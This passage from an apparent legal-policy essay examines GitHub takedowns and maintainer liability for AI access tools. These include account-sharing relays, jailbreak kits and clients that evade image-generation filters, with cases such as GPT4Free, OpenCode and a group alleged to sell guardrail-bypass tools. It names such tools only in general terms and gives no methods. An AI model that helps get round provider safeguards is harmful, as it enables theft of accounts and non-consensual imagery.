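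Counter-notices can get code restored, at least for a time. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod 'Multi Theft Auto'* describes a project that came back after a counter-notice because Take-Two, the publisher of the *Grand Theft Auto* games, did not sue. GitHub would not comment on whether the original notice was authentic. Two other projects based on the games, re3 and reVC, also came back after a counter-notice but later went down again.

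### Tools that contain no copied files

GitHub's copyright takedown procedure works well against copied files, but a relay that volunteers wrote from scratch contains none of the provider's code, and a jailbreak prompt is usually its author's own writing. In such cases, the provider has no infringed work to name. Even strong evidence that the tool breaks the provider's terms of service doesn't help, because GitHub accepts only copyright complaints through this procedure.

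The provider can instead allege circumvention under section 1201. Section 512 does not cover such claims, so GitHub has written its own rules for them. The claimant must describe the technical measure, how it controls access to a copyrighted work, and how the project is designed to get past it. GitHub's engineers and lawyers then check the claim. If they can't tell whether it is valid, they leave the project up. If they find it valid, they contact the maintainer before disabling anything, and try again if nobody answers. GitHub also offers to refer the maintainer to a lawyer paid by its Developer Defense Fund.

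An allegation that a whole repository infringes copyright can take a project offline without warning and without anyone examining the merits, so a claimant has good reason to allege copying if it can.

GitHub's Acceptable Use Policies ban software that bypasses checks on product licence keys, and GitHub doesn't give most of these cases its special review because it considers them straightforward. Harder cases still get the full review, "for example in the case of jailbreaks". GitHub probably had phones and games consoles in mind, but the maintainer of a jailbreak kit for chatbots could reasonably rely on the same words. A relay is harder to classify. A provider could compare its login check to a licence check, and the relay's maintainer could answer that somebody paid for the accounts.

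GitHub received 645 circumvention claims in 2025, up from 63 in 2020, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. Part of the increase came about because GitHub changed its form in 2022 to ask claimants directly about circumvention.

### youtube-dl

GitHub adopted the special review after a dispute over youtube-dl, an open-source program that downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. In October 2020 the RIAA, which represents American record companies, told GitHub that the program circumvented YouTube's protection and that its test code used copyrighted songs as examples. GitHub removed the project.

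Journalists, archivists and human-rights groups objected to the takedown because they used the program to save videos that might disappear. A GitHub spokesperson quoted in WITNESS's *Archivists’ Victory over Overbroad Copyright Claim* called section 1201 "outdated and too broad" as applied to source code, but said the company has to comply with it.

GitHub restored youtube-dl in November, after an EFF lawyer wrote to explain how it worked. Pixel Envy's *GitHub Reinstates youtube-dl After RIAA Demanded Its Removal* quotes the letter's main argument, that the program does not circumvent anything because YouTube itself provides the means to access the videos. A maintainer also removed the references to copyrighted songs. GitHub then announced the new review process and a $1 million defence fund.

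The project is still on GitHub, though similar complaints took its separate website offline. Its defence would not fit an account-sharing relay as well, because AI providers do not offer their models to every visitor the way YouTube offers its videos.

### Yuzu

Yuzu was an open-source emulator that let people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer. It came without games or the keys needed to decrypt them, so users had to supply both. In February 2024 Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the company behind it, for trafficking in a circumvention tool.

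The parties settled within about a week. Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million, stop distributing Yuzu and give up its website. The court entered the injunction by agreement, so no judge decided a dispute over whether the emulator was lawful.

Copies of Yuzu appeared almost at once. The code host GitLab removed one successor, Suyu, within weeks, and the project moved to its own server. That spring, GitHub disabled a network of 8,535 repositories containing Yuzu's code after another notice from Nintendo. The settlement ended the original team's work, but it did not eliminate the code or stop other people from developing it. It was also unusually easy to enforce because Tropic Haze was an American company with income from supporters, whereas a student working abroad under a pseudonym is harder to find and has less to lose.

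### Four files and 102,000 repositories

Wand is an app that gives players advantages in single-player games, such as infinite health. Wand-Enhancer, an open-source program, unlocked the app's paid features without payment. In November 2026, a firm called Web Sheriff sent GitHub a notice on behalf of Wand's owner, WeMod. The notice listed four files and alleged copyright infringement and circumvention.

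Van der Sar, in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, explains how four files led to the largest takedown that TorrentFreak knows of. The project published no ready-made program, and its instructions told each user to create a fork and build a copy there, which probably accounts for most of the forks. Web Sheriff stated that "all or most" of the forks infringed, and GitHub acted against the whole network. GitHub's takedowns in all of 2025 had affected 47,228 repositories.

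In its published note, GitHub referred to copyright infringement and the separate ban on bypassing licence checks, but not to the circumvention claim. When WeMod complained about an earlier tool with the same purpose in 2024, GitHub found too little information to support a circumvention claim but removed the tool on copyright grounds. Other toolmakers can learn little from either decision about what GitHub considers circumvention.

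The maintainer deleted the four files within days, and the main repository stayed online. But on 20 November the maintainer retired the project and recommended a different client, which works through the player's own Wand account and does not advertise any unlocking. Many people who had forked the original were worse off. At least some older forks remained disabled, although their owners had probably only followed the installation instructions. Van der Sar found no federal lawsuit over the program.

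### What has happened to AI tools

AI providers have sent GitHub notices about copied code, but against tools that copy nothing they have mostly used other methods.

An early dispute concerned GPT4Free, which gave people free access to OpenAI's models by sending their questions through the websites of other companies that paid OpenAI for the answers. In 2023 OpenAI wrote to the maintainer, a European student known as Xtekky, demanding the project's removal within five days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Threatens Popular GitHub Project With Lawsuit Over API Use* reports that Xtekky refused and told OpenAI to file a formal request with GitHub. Xtekky had already removed the code for three websites and offered to do the same for any other site whose owner asked.

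OpenAI would have had difficulty writing a takedown request for GPT4Free, since it did not own the websites the program used and the program did not need to copy OpenAI's code. The project survived, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded new code in the project's repository in December 2025. No court is known to have ruled on GPT4Free.

In March 2025 Anthropic used the copyright procedure against OpenAGI, a coding assistant that someone had built from code extracted from Claude Code. In the notice, which GitHub (2025) published, Anthropic quoted the project's own statement that it had "removed the authentication requirements". But Anthropic answered "No" to the form's question about whether it had technical measures to control access to its work. The copied files were enough without a circumvention claim. GitHub disabled 15 repositories, including three that Anthropic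 had not listed. OpenAGI's users still had to supply an Anthropic API key, so they were apparently paying for the model.

A year later Anthropic sent a much larger notice after Claude Code's source code leaked. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, including forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. The one repository Anthropic named was in the same network as its public one, so the takedown covered both. TechDefused quotes Anthropic's explanation that the takedown "reached more repositories than intended". Anthropic withdrew the notice for everything except the named repository and 96 forks, about 1% of what GitHub had disabled.

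OpenCode, an independent coding tool, let people use their Claude subscriptions. Anthropic first tried to block such programs technically, VentureBeat reported. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, it then sent OpenCode's developers legal demands in March 2026, and Dax Raad, the tool's creator, removed the subscription login and the code that made requests look as if they came from Claude Code. Users voted 540 to 18 against the change on the project's page. Within hours, someone had published a plugin that restored the login. No court is known to have ruled on OpenCode.

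De3u, the image client in Microsoft's lawsuit, was no longer on GitHub by January 2025. Microsoft alleges that members of the group tried to delete the repository after Microsoft seized their website, so GitHub may never have had to decide whether to remove it. Removing the code would not have ended the scheme. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft sues cybercriminal operation that developed tools to bypass AI safety guardrails* (2025), the group allegedly resold access along with detailed instructions for using the tools.

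Sub2api, the relay software on most of the servers that Team Cymru found, has stayed on GitHub. NewReleases' *Sub2API 0.1.141* records one of its updates from the summer of 2026, and Beam's *Wei-Shaw/sub2api* lists 448 contributors. No provider is known to have sent GitHub a takedown notice against it. One version of the project's introduction, preserved in a fork, warns that using the software may violate Anthropic's terms. Anthropic could use that warning in a contract dispute, but not to support a copyright notice. If a provider found its own code in the project, it could ask GitHub to disable the whole network of forks at once.

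### GitHub's own rules

GitHub can also remove a project under its own policies, even if no copyright is involved. Its rules expressly allow dual-use security code, including working exploits, because publishing such code helps people fix vulnerabilities. They forbid using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", such as downtime or data loss. If attackers are using a research project on a large scale, GitHub may temporarily restrict it, usually by requiring people to log in to see it. It treats full removal as a last resort.

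These rules clearly allow a collection of jailbreaks for testing models, and also a plain gateway, even if thieves use it too. A program that searches for leaked API keys and feeds them into a relay breaks the rules, because running up somebody else's bill is a fairly clear case of overconsuming their resources, another of the harms on GitHub's list.

GitHub also prohibits using its site "for propagating abuse on other platforms". This rule appears in a section on spam and fake accounts, but a broad reading could cover a relay that breaks a provider's rules. GitHub has apparently not adopted that reading, since it has left sub2api online.

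GitHub has a more specific rule for image tools. It bans projects that are designed for, or promote, making sexual images of people without their consent, which gives victims a more direct route to a takedown than copyright law does. In September 2026 GitHub proposed a separate policy on synthetic media and AI tools that would also expressly ban tools for child sexual abuse material and for terrorist content.

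These rules leave GitHub a lot of discretion. In May 2026 it deleted the account of a researcher called Nightmare-Eclipse, who had published six working Windows exploits in six weeks. Reinhardt reports in *GitHub banned the researcher dropping Windows zero-days* that copies were already on rival hosts and Telegram. Indicator describes a milder case, in which Roelof Temmingh, who created a well-known tool for online investigations, was adding links to a page of research resources when the page and his whole account disappeared from public view.

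Neither case proves that Microsoft interfered, and any host might worry about a series of unpatched exploits. But a maintainer whose tool evades Azure's filters has reason to want someone other than GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, to make the decision. GitHub's special review of circumvention claims partly addresses this concern, because claimants have to explain their claims in writing and GitHub publishes the notices it acts on. A ban under the Acceptable Use Policies may come with much less explanation.

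### What removal achieves

Removal does the most damage to software that needs constant repair. A relay stops working when a provider changes its interface or learns to recognise the relay's traffic, so an old copy may be useless within weeks unless someone capable keeps updating it. When Wand-Enhancer's maintainer gave up, tens of thousands of people had forked it, but most were users who could not have taken over. Sub2api has hundreds of contributors, as well as commercial sponsors with a reason to pay for repairs.

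A project that leaves GitHub also becomes harder to find and trust. New users can't tell which copy is real, which is a serious problem for a program that handles account credentials. Sub2API's introduction already includes a warning that other websites use its name. Some people will give up, especially those who only wanted a cheaper subscription, but determined resellers will continue. A few users who keep looking may install a copy that steals their keys.

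Removing a project from GitHub can also disrupt copies hosted elsewhere. The instructions in a copy of Sub2API on the Chinese code host CNB still use an installation script that downloads the program from GitHub. If GitHub removed the project, those instructions would fail until somebody edited them. This would inconvenience a competent programmer but may well stop a beginner. Relays already running would continue to work.

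Legal letters deter people who have a reputation and a business to protect. OpenCode complied quickly, while Xtekky, a student, refused. The most careful developers are probably the easiest to frighten, so a provider that relies on letters may take down the tools of people who would have negotiated, while the resellers' tools stay up.

Overbroad takedown notices also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's mistaken 2026 notice cut off thousands of developers from forks of a repository that the company had invited them to copy. Anthropic corrected the mistake quickly because it was embarrassing and public. Somebody who loses one fork to an obscure company's notice has to spend hours on a counter-notice or give up the fork. The law allows damages claims against senders who knowingly misrepresent that something infringes, but an honest mistake about 8,000 repositories does not meet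 that test.

For most relays, providers will get more from blocking the traffic and closing the accounts than from removing the code. A technical change affects every fork, including copies on foreign hosts, and doesn't require anyone to prove infringement. Xtekky made a similar point about the websites GPT4Free used, which could have secured their own connections but had not done so when he warned them. Removal makes more sense for a client that people use to make sexual images of real people. Many of its users could not rebuild it, and if some give up, fewer people may be depicted in fake images.

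## Do free-software norms and licences shield a maintainer?

Someone harmed through a published tool may seek compensation from its maintainer, whether or not a code host has removed the project. Open-source programmers often reply that free software is for everyone and every purpose, or point to the licence, which disclaims liability. Both are weak defences against an injured third party. Negligence law protects maintainers better, because it seldom makes one person pay for a financial loss caused by another person's crime.

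### Freedom to run a program

The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines free software by four freedoms, numbered from zero. Freedom 0 is the freedom to run the program "as you wish, for any purpose". The others are the freedoms to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. It adds that the user's purpose is what matters, and that a developer may not impose their own.

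The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences, applies a longer test with the same practical result. Under criteria 5 and 6 of *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, a licence may not discriminate against any person or group, or stop anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. In its FAQ, the Initiative tells authors they cannot keep "evil people" from using an open-source program.

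Free-software norms govern what a licence may contain, and they don't exempt anybody from the law. Richard Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, defends the freedom to run software for any purpose (freedom 0) by comparing a program to a pen, whose maker should have no say over what people write with it. But he says that a fraudster who uses free software is still guilty of fraud. He adds that developers choose which functions to build and need not write features for activities they disapprove of. A maintainer who disguises a relay as the provider's own app therefore can't claim that free-software principles required it.

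Those principles also allow safeguards. According to the GNU Project, a program that rejects certain inputs is still free, because users can change the code. A maintainer could make an image client refuse requests for sexual pictures of real people and still call it free software. Someone else could fork the client and remove the check, but that would be their decision.

Since every open-source licence permits every use, the permission by itself is poor evidence that a maintainer wanted people to misuse the program.

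### Licences that forbid misuse

If the licence forbade running the relay on stolen accounts, the relay would no longer be open source as the Open Source Initiative defines it. Meshed Insights' *No To “No Hacking” Clauses* (2017) gives this answer to a reader who wanted a licence that prohibited hacking. The definition rules out any such clause, which lawyers call a field-of-use restriction, however bad the forbidden use is.

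A clause that only requires users to obey the law can also stop a licence from counting as free or open source. The Open Source Initiative lets a licence remind people of export restrictions but not make compliance a condition. The GNU Project rejects any licence that requires compliance with the licence of a nonfree program, and would presumably object to one that required users to follow an AI provider's terms. The maintainer can instead put a warning in the project's introduction, as the sub2api project has done.

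Some developers give up the open-source label to use a responsible AI licence, or RAIL, which lists forbidden uses. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) gives the example of a model for identifying bacterial diseases, whose licence might forbid diagnosing a patient with the model alone. Wording varies between licences, so a company that combines several models may have to follow several lists. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), RAILs cover 12.1% of models on the Hugging Face hub, against 61.5% for conventional open-source licences. These figures are for models and don't show how often developers of relays or clients use such clauses.

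*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early proposal for licences that restrict how software is used, acknowledges that developers can't add such restrictions to code released under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, because that licence requires them to pass on the freedoms they received. It also acknowledges that enforcement would mean extra work for developers, many of whom are volunteers with little money for it.

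The main weakness of a misuse clause is enforcing it against thieves. A person who loads a relay with stolen keys already risks a criminal charge and won't worry much about a volunteer's copyright claim. But a company that wants a gateway for its own staff will have its lawyers read the clause, and may choose another program. Liw.fi's *stop evil* similarly complains that misuse clauses mostly burden people who follow rules.

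A restriction can still have some practical use. A reseller who breaks a licence condition may be infringing the maintainer's copyright, so the maintainer could ask GitHub to remove the reseller's fork. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* proposes "M-licences", which would let developers add restrictions later as problems appear. The GNU Project would not call such software free, because the project requires the freedoms to be irrevocable for anyone who has done nothing wrong. Keeping the power to add restrictions also carries a legal risk, since a claimant could ask why the maintainer never used it.

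### What "as is" means

Nearly all software licences include a disclaimer. The popular MIT licence provides the program "as is", without warranty, and disclaims the authors' liability for claims or damages. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) traces the practice partly to the idea that people who get something free should not expect a promise of quality. American courts have mostly enforced disclaimers in software licences unless they found the terms unconscionable.

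A disclaimer divides risk between the person who grants the licence and the person who accepts it. For example, an operator who took a relay "as is" will probably have to bear the loss if a bug in it sends customers the wrong bills and half of them leave.

Even between these two, the protection has limits. Courts generally won't let people use a contract to escape liability for harm they cause intentionally or recklessly. Maintainers can also weaken a disclaimer by making promises elsewhere. Pusey (2025) warned in a talk for programmers, *What you ship might sue you*, that describing a product as "secure-by-design" or "AI-safe" might create an express warranty, a specific, legally enforceable promise.

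The disclaimer in a maintainer's licence can't take away the claims of people who never agreed to it, such as a woman who finds fake nude pictures of herself online or a company billed for the use of its stolen key. A reader made this point in reply to an essay on AI liability in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author wanted contracts to settle more disputes. The reader wrote that bystanders have no duty to make a contract with an AI company, so the law still has to decide who bears their losses.

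The provider is usually not a party to the licence either. Even if one of its engineers downloads the relay to study it, a court is unlikely to find that the provider gave up its claim over what other people did with the program.

Under the Apache licence, anyone who redistributes the program and offers customers a warranty of their own must indemnify the original contributors against claims arising from that warranty. *Unlimited Indemnity for Unpaid Developers?* (Mitchell, 2023) discusses an essay by the Linux developer James Bottomley that points to this clause as part of an answer to developer liability. The clause would not stop a third party from suing the maintainer, and the duty to indemnify is worth very little if the reseller is anonymous.

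### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, broke it by failing to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. Unlike inducement or aiding and abetting, negligence doesn't require an intention to help a wrongdoer, so it is the natural claim against a maintainer who was only careless.

In American law, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owe others a duty of reasonable care, but they have no general duty to control what strangers do. A claimant and a maintainer will therefore disagree about whether the maintainer created the risk by publishing the tool or the user created it.

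Foreseeing misuse doesn't always create a duty to prevent it. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing and distribution. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty, because too many steps separated the manufacturers from the shootings and the number of possible claimants was very large. It left open whether a duty might exist if a manufacturer knew, or had reason to know, that particular distributors were regularly supplying the illegal market.

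By the same reasoning, a maintainer who has only read about stolen API keys in the news probably owes nothing to the keys' owners. The maintainer's position is weaker if they supply custom versions of the tool to a reseller whom several victims have already identified as a thief.

Even if maintainers have a duty of care, it is hard to say what reasonable care would require. *Hyperdimensional* gives the lack of an agreed standard of care as one reason negligence claims against software developers have rarely succeeded. A maintainer can test a relay for bugs, but testing cannot stop an operator from using it with stolen accounts. For a tool that works as designed, taking care would usually mean leaving out a feature or not publishing the tool.

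If a user commits a crime with the tool, the maintainer can argue that the user's free choice broke the chain of causation between publication and harm. Courts often accept this argument, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A locksmith who hands a stranger the key to somebody's flat can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because the risk of burglary is the reason not to hand over the key.

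The maintainer of a plain gateway has a good defence, since people would have ordinary reasons to publish and use gateways even if nobody stole keys. That defence is much weaker for someone who publishes a program that collects other people's exposed keys and tests whether they work.

Negligence law mainly compensates injury to people and damage to property. American courts usually refuse to compensate a purely financial loss unless the parties had a contract or some other special relationship. The owner of a stolen API key has lost only money, and so has a provider whose customers shared one subscription. This rule may therefore be the maintainer's strongest defence for most misuse of relays.

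Choi cites research showing that some courts have made exceptions to the rule and let people sue for financial losses after data breaches. In a typical breach, though, the defendant was storing the victim's information. A relay operator who stores customers' keys and loses them is in a similar position, but a maintainer who never held the keys is not.

The woman in the fake pictures has suffered more than a financial loss, but courts also restrict negligence claims for emotional harm without physical injury. She will usually do better with an intentional tort claim or a claim under a statute written for such images.

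Physical harm would remove much of this protection. Pusey points to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida treated the app as a product and let a product-liability claim go ahead. Character Technologies ran the chatbot itself, unlike a volunteer who posts prompts. But if a jailbreak kit helped somebody poison a neighbour, its author could not rely on the rule about financial loss.

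### Choi and the immunity of charities

Most writers on software liability would not hold volunteers liable. Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, cites a review of the scholarship in which no article favoured making open-source developers liable, but he thinks the consensus is mistaken. In a later essay, *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), he applies this view to AI models and says that special treatment for open source draws on a "discredited theory of charitable immunity".

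Massachusetts adopted charitable immunity in 1876, and by 1938 about 40 states protected charities from lawsuits over harm they caused. Most states abandoned the immunity from the 1940s onward. Judges saw no reason why a patient injured in a charitable hospital should go uncompensated because the hospital meant well, and charities could by then buy liability insurance. Even at its height, the immunity generally covered institutions and not individuals who helped others, so a lone programmer would probably never have qualified.

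Choi then looks at gifts that lawmakers especially wanted to encourage. Businesses feared being sued over donated food, so California passed a law to protect donors in 1977. Within about ten years every state had one, though none gave complete immunity. The federal food donation act of 1996 protects donors who give apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or intentionally cause harm. Nearly all states also protect suppliers of donated blood from strict liability, which requires no fault, but still allow negligence claims.

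He proposes a similar compromise for code. Maintainers would be liable for gross negligence or for falling below the accepted practice of their profession, but not for every mistake. Code hosts would have their own duties, such as checking contributors' identities, and academic code would have a safe harbour.

The argument persuasively answers the claim that a gift can never lead to liability, but Choi is mainly concerned with code that fails the people who rely on it. His example is XZ Utils, a compression program installed on hundreds of millions of computers and maintained by one unpaid person. Someone using a false name spent more than two years gaining control of the program, then added a backdoor in February 2024. Another volunteer noticed it before the compromised code spread widely.

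The comparison with tainted food would fit a relay with a hidden flaw that leaked its users' keys. It does not fit a relay that shares accounts exactly as its project page promises, because the sharing is not hidden and the people complaining about it never relied on the relay. Choi's rule would also leave most of the maintainer's other defences intact, because even a company that sold the same program could argue that it owed no duty, that a criminal intervened, or that the claimant lost only money.

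The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 gives limited protection from liability to people who volunteer for non-profit organisations, though not to the organisations themselves. It might help someone who maintains a project for a software foundation, but not a person working alone.

### Atkinson's critique

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) makes a different argument against open-source exceptionalism in generative AI. A former lawyer for Ai2, a non-profit that publishes open models, he examines Ai2, Hugging Face and Meta. He argues that releasing the result openly does not excuse copyright infringement, privacy violations or broken contracts. He finds little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones do, and would exempt only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

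His argument is aimed at organisations with staff, money and legal advice, so it applies less well to a student who publishes code on GitHub. His principle of equal treatment is still useful for access tools. A subscriber who breaks a provider's terms to build a client is in breach whether the client is free or sold. The principle also means that openness should not make a maintainer liable where a company selling the program would not be.

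### Arguments for leniency

The fairness argument is that maintainers do work that companies profit from. Sharma (2023), in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons*, describes an overburdened system for maintaining more than three-quarters of the world's code, which companies strain further while profiting from the code. Choi cites a count in which about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects had one maintainer. Even a failed lawsuit could cost such a maintainer more than the project ever earned. This is a good reason to limit damages and discourage weak claims, but it is less convincing when the maintainer takes money from businesses that resell AI accounts.

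Maintainers also say they can't control what people do with copies. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022) quotes a developer of face-swapping software who said much the same about uses he disagreed with. Most face-swapped videos online are sexual and show women who did not consent. He couldn't recall the copies, but in negligence cases courts consider the decision to publish as well as what happens later. A developer who can't withdraw a program has more reason to think about its likely uses before releasing it.

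The economic argument rests on the value of shared code. Choi cites an estimate that recreating the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4 billion, while having every company that uses it recreate it separately would cost $8.8 trillion. These figures cover the packages and libraries that companies build into their own software and websites, so they don't measure the value of a client for evading image filters. They are indirectly relevant because relay programs and plain gateways share so much code. If a court made relay maintainers liable under a vague test, the maintainer of a plain gateway might stop work too.

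Choi replies that open source already has too much amateur code and too few skilled maintainers, so some discouragement might do good. That could be true of abandoned libraries with security holes. But careful maintainers of gateways may be the first to leave, because the anonymous author of a relay for thieves has less to fear from a court.

### Open source in EU law

The European Union has written special treatment for open source into three recent laws. Each draws the line somewhat differently.

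The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts open-source programs that people write and share "outside the course of a commercial activity". If a company builds a volunteer's code into a product and sells it, an injured customer can claim against the company but not the volunteer. Manufacturers can't avoid this liability through a contract, so an "as is" clause doesn't protect a commercial supplier.

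The **Cyber Resilience Act** sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. On his Hansen Partnership blog, Bottomley objected that a draft was designed to override the no-warranty clauses open source relies on. He also thought that most open source is commercial and so would fall outside the exception for non-commercial projects. The final law added a category with lighter duties, the "open-source software steward", for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but aren't its manufacturer. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot fine it for breaking the Act. An individual can't be a steward, and a volunteer who earns nothing from a project generally has no duties under the Act. Most of the requirements start in December 2027.

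The **AI Act** sets obligations for developers and deployers according to risk (Kazeeva, 2026, *Perspectives for Open Source AI*). It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or come under its transparency rules. Open models also get lighter documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains unclear which models count as open source. That question will seldom matter to the maintainer of a relay. A program that only forwards prompts generates nothing itself, so it probably isn't an AI system, and an open licence on the relay does not make the provider's model open.

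### When a relay project becomes commercial

The introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act gives the most detailed guidance on what counts as commercial activity. The signs include charging for the software, charging more for technical support than it costs to provide, using the software as a platform for selling other services, and accepting donations above the project's costs with the aim of making a profit. A project does not become commercial just because it receives money from a company that uses the software or because it publishes regular releases.

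A maintainer who spends €40 a month on a website and test accounts and receives €30 from a sponsor is almost certainly running a non-commercial project. If ten relay sellers instead each pay €500 a month to have their logos and links on the project page, the maintainer receives €5,000 and keeps nearly all of it. The sellers have bought advertising, even if the maintainer calls it sponsorship of a free project, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that the maintainer publishes the software partly for profit. The guidance was not written with such payments in mind, so the result is uncertain. No court or regulator is known to have decided whether sub2api, which has sponsors of this kind, is commercial.

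Paid hosting is a clearer case. A maintainer who sells access to a hosted copy and uses the free version to attract customers is using the software to sell another service. If an unrelated company sells the hosting and pays the maintainer nothing, only that company is acting commercially. American law has no equivalent test, though Pusey suggested that courts there might treat a company's funding of maintainers as commercial distribution.

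A commercial relay would come under more of these rules, but the rules are mostly about defects. Under the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. A hobbyist whose family photographs disappeared because of a bug in a commercial relay might have a claim. A provider that lost subscription income would not, because it is not an individual and the directive excludes purely financial loss.

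If the client was commercial, the woman in the fake pictures could claim for a diagnosed psychological illness, but she would have to persuade a court that the client was defective even though it did exactly what its user wanted. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, so she could argue that this use was predictable because the client was advertised for undressing photographs. No court is known to have accepted this argument.

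The Cyber Resilience Act would help her even less, since it is meant to protect products from attack. A relay that encrypts its stored keys and fixes flaws promptly could satisfy the Act even if it pooled accounts in breach of every provider's terms.

Maintainers who are exempt from these laws are still subject to national law. In Germany, for example, anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that offends public policy must pay compensation, even if the loss is purely financial. A volunteer who helped a reseller use accounts they both knew were stolen could be liable under that rule, even if unpaid.

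## Which liability rule would work best?

For most of these tools, the best rule would make maintainers liable only if they intended the wrong that a user committed. A stricter rule is justified for programs built to defeat a safeguard against grave harm, such as a filter that blocks sexual images of real people. A legislature has at least five options, and under each, users and operators would remain liable for their own conduct, as would a maintainer who also steals keys or runs a relay.

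### Five possible rules

A legislature could decide that publishing code never makes anyone liable. A claimant would then have to prove that the maintainer did something more, such as hosting a relay or supplying accounts, which a careful maintainer could avoid. This rule would protect every lawful project, but it would also protect someone who writes a program to digitally undress a particular classmate in photographs and gives it to people who asked for it.

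An intent rule would extend *Cox v. Sony Music* beyond copyright. The claimant would have to prove that a user committed a wrong and that the maintainer either encouraged it or offered a tool with no substantial lawful use. A careful maintainer would describe the tool honestly and refuse to help anyone who admits to misusing it, but would have no duty to look for misuse.

Under a knowledge rule, the claimant would have to prove that the maintainer knew of the misuse, could reasonably have reduced it, and did nothing. A careful maintainer would read complaints, keep a record of the replies, and withdraw help or change the program if a complaint was sound. This is a lot to ask of a volunteer. A provider could use automated software to send complaints, as the music companies did to Cox, and an unpaid person might not be able to check them as fast as they arrived.

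The knowledge rule also gives maintainers a reason to avoid learning about misuse. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of liability will discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A maintainer can avoid finding out about misuse even more easily, by closing the page where users report problems.

A ban on tools designed mainly to defeat safeguards would resemble section 1201, but the claimant would not have to identify a copyrighted work or prove that anyone had used the tool. A careful maintainer would have to judge a tool's main purpose before publishing it. Anyone relying on a research exception would also need evidence that they had done testing and warned the provider.

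A safe harbour would protect maintainers who perform listed duties. A claimant would have to prove that the maintainer neglected one of them, then prove the rest of the case under the rule that would otherwise apply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes something similar for companies that develop advanced models. The protection would cover tort claims over users' misuse, but not claims under statutes. A weaker version would have courts presume that the developer is not liable unless the claimant produces enough evidence to the contrary.

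For maintainers, the duties might include publishing a contact address, answering specific reports of crime within two weeks, leaving out features that collect other people's keys, and choosing secure defaults. A safe harbour adds little where the law requires intent, because a careful maintainer would win anyway. It helps more where courts apply negligence or a knowledge rule.

### The four tools under each rule

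The table is based on three assumptions: the user commits theft or fraud or makes a sexual image of someone without their consent, the tool ban covers every kind of safeguard, and a maintainer who does not meet the safe harbour's duties is subject to the knowledge rule.

| Tool | No liability for publishing | Intent | Knowledge | Tool ban | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | Not liable | Liable only for encouraging theft | Liable for ignoring a specific report they could act on | Not liable | Protected if they perform the duties |
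| Account-sharing relay | Not liable | Liable for encouraging the use of stolen accounts | Liable for still helping a reseller they know is a thief | Usually liable | Protected if the duties allow pooling |
| Jailbreak kit | Not liable | Liable if they wrote it to help cause a particular harm | Seldom liable, because they rarely know who uses it | Liable unless the research exception applies | Protected if they warn providers before publishing |
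| Filter-evading client | Not liable | Liable for promoting it for abusive images | Liable for ignoring reports of abuse while improving it | Liable unless the research exception applies | Protected if it still blocks abusive images |

The intent rule and the tool ban differ most for relays. Suppose two people publish identical relays, one with instructions for sharing a subscription within a family and the other with instructions for loading stolen keys. Only the second person is liable under the intent rule, but both are liable under a ban that covers usage limits, because both programs exist to get around those limits.

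For jailbreak kits, the intent rule and the ban differ mainly in who has to prove their case. A claimant must show under the intent rule that the author wanted to help somebody cause harm, whereas under the ban the author must show that the kit was for research. A university can produce an approved study plan, but a teenager who found a real flaw may have no evidence except the kit.

The ban works best against filter-evading clients. A maintainer who knows the law can publish a client that disables an image filter and say nothing about what it is for. If its users mostly make fake nudes, a victim will struggle to prove that the maintainer encouraged them, and the maintainer will point to a few artists as lawful users. A court applying the ban could infer the client's purpose from its design.

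### When most users are resellers

Suppose a scan finds that resellers run 7,000 of a plain gateway's 10,000 installations, and companies using their own keys run the other 3,000. The maintainer reads the results, but has never advertised to resellers, doesn't know which installations are theirs, and cannot switch any of them off.

Under the intent rule, the maintainer can keep publishing the tool, because knowing who uses a program is different from wanting them to misuse it, and the 3,000 companies are making substantial lawful use of it. The result under the knowledge rule depends on what the maintainer must know. If general knowledge is enough for liability, the maintainer has to stop publishing or remove features such as separate billing. The companies would lose updates, while the resellers could keep using the last release or move to a fork. If the claimant must prove knowledge of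 a particular wrongdoer, the scan has little effect on the maintainer's liability until somebody identifies one.

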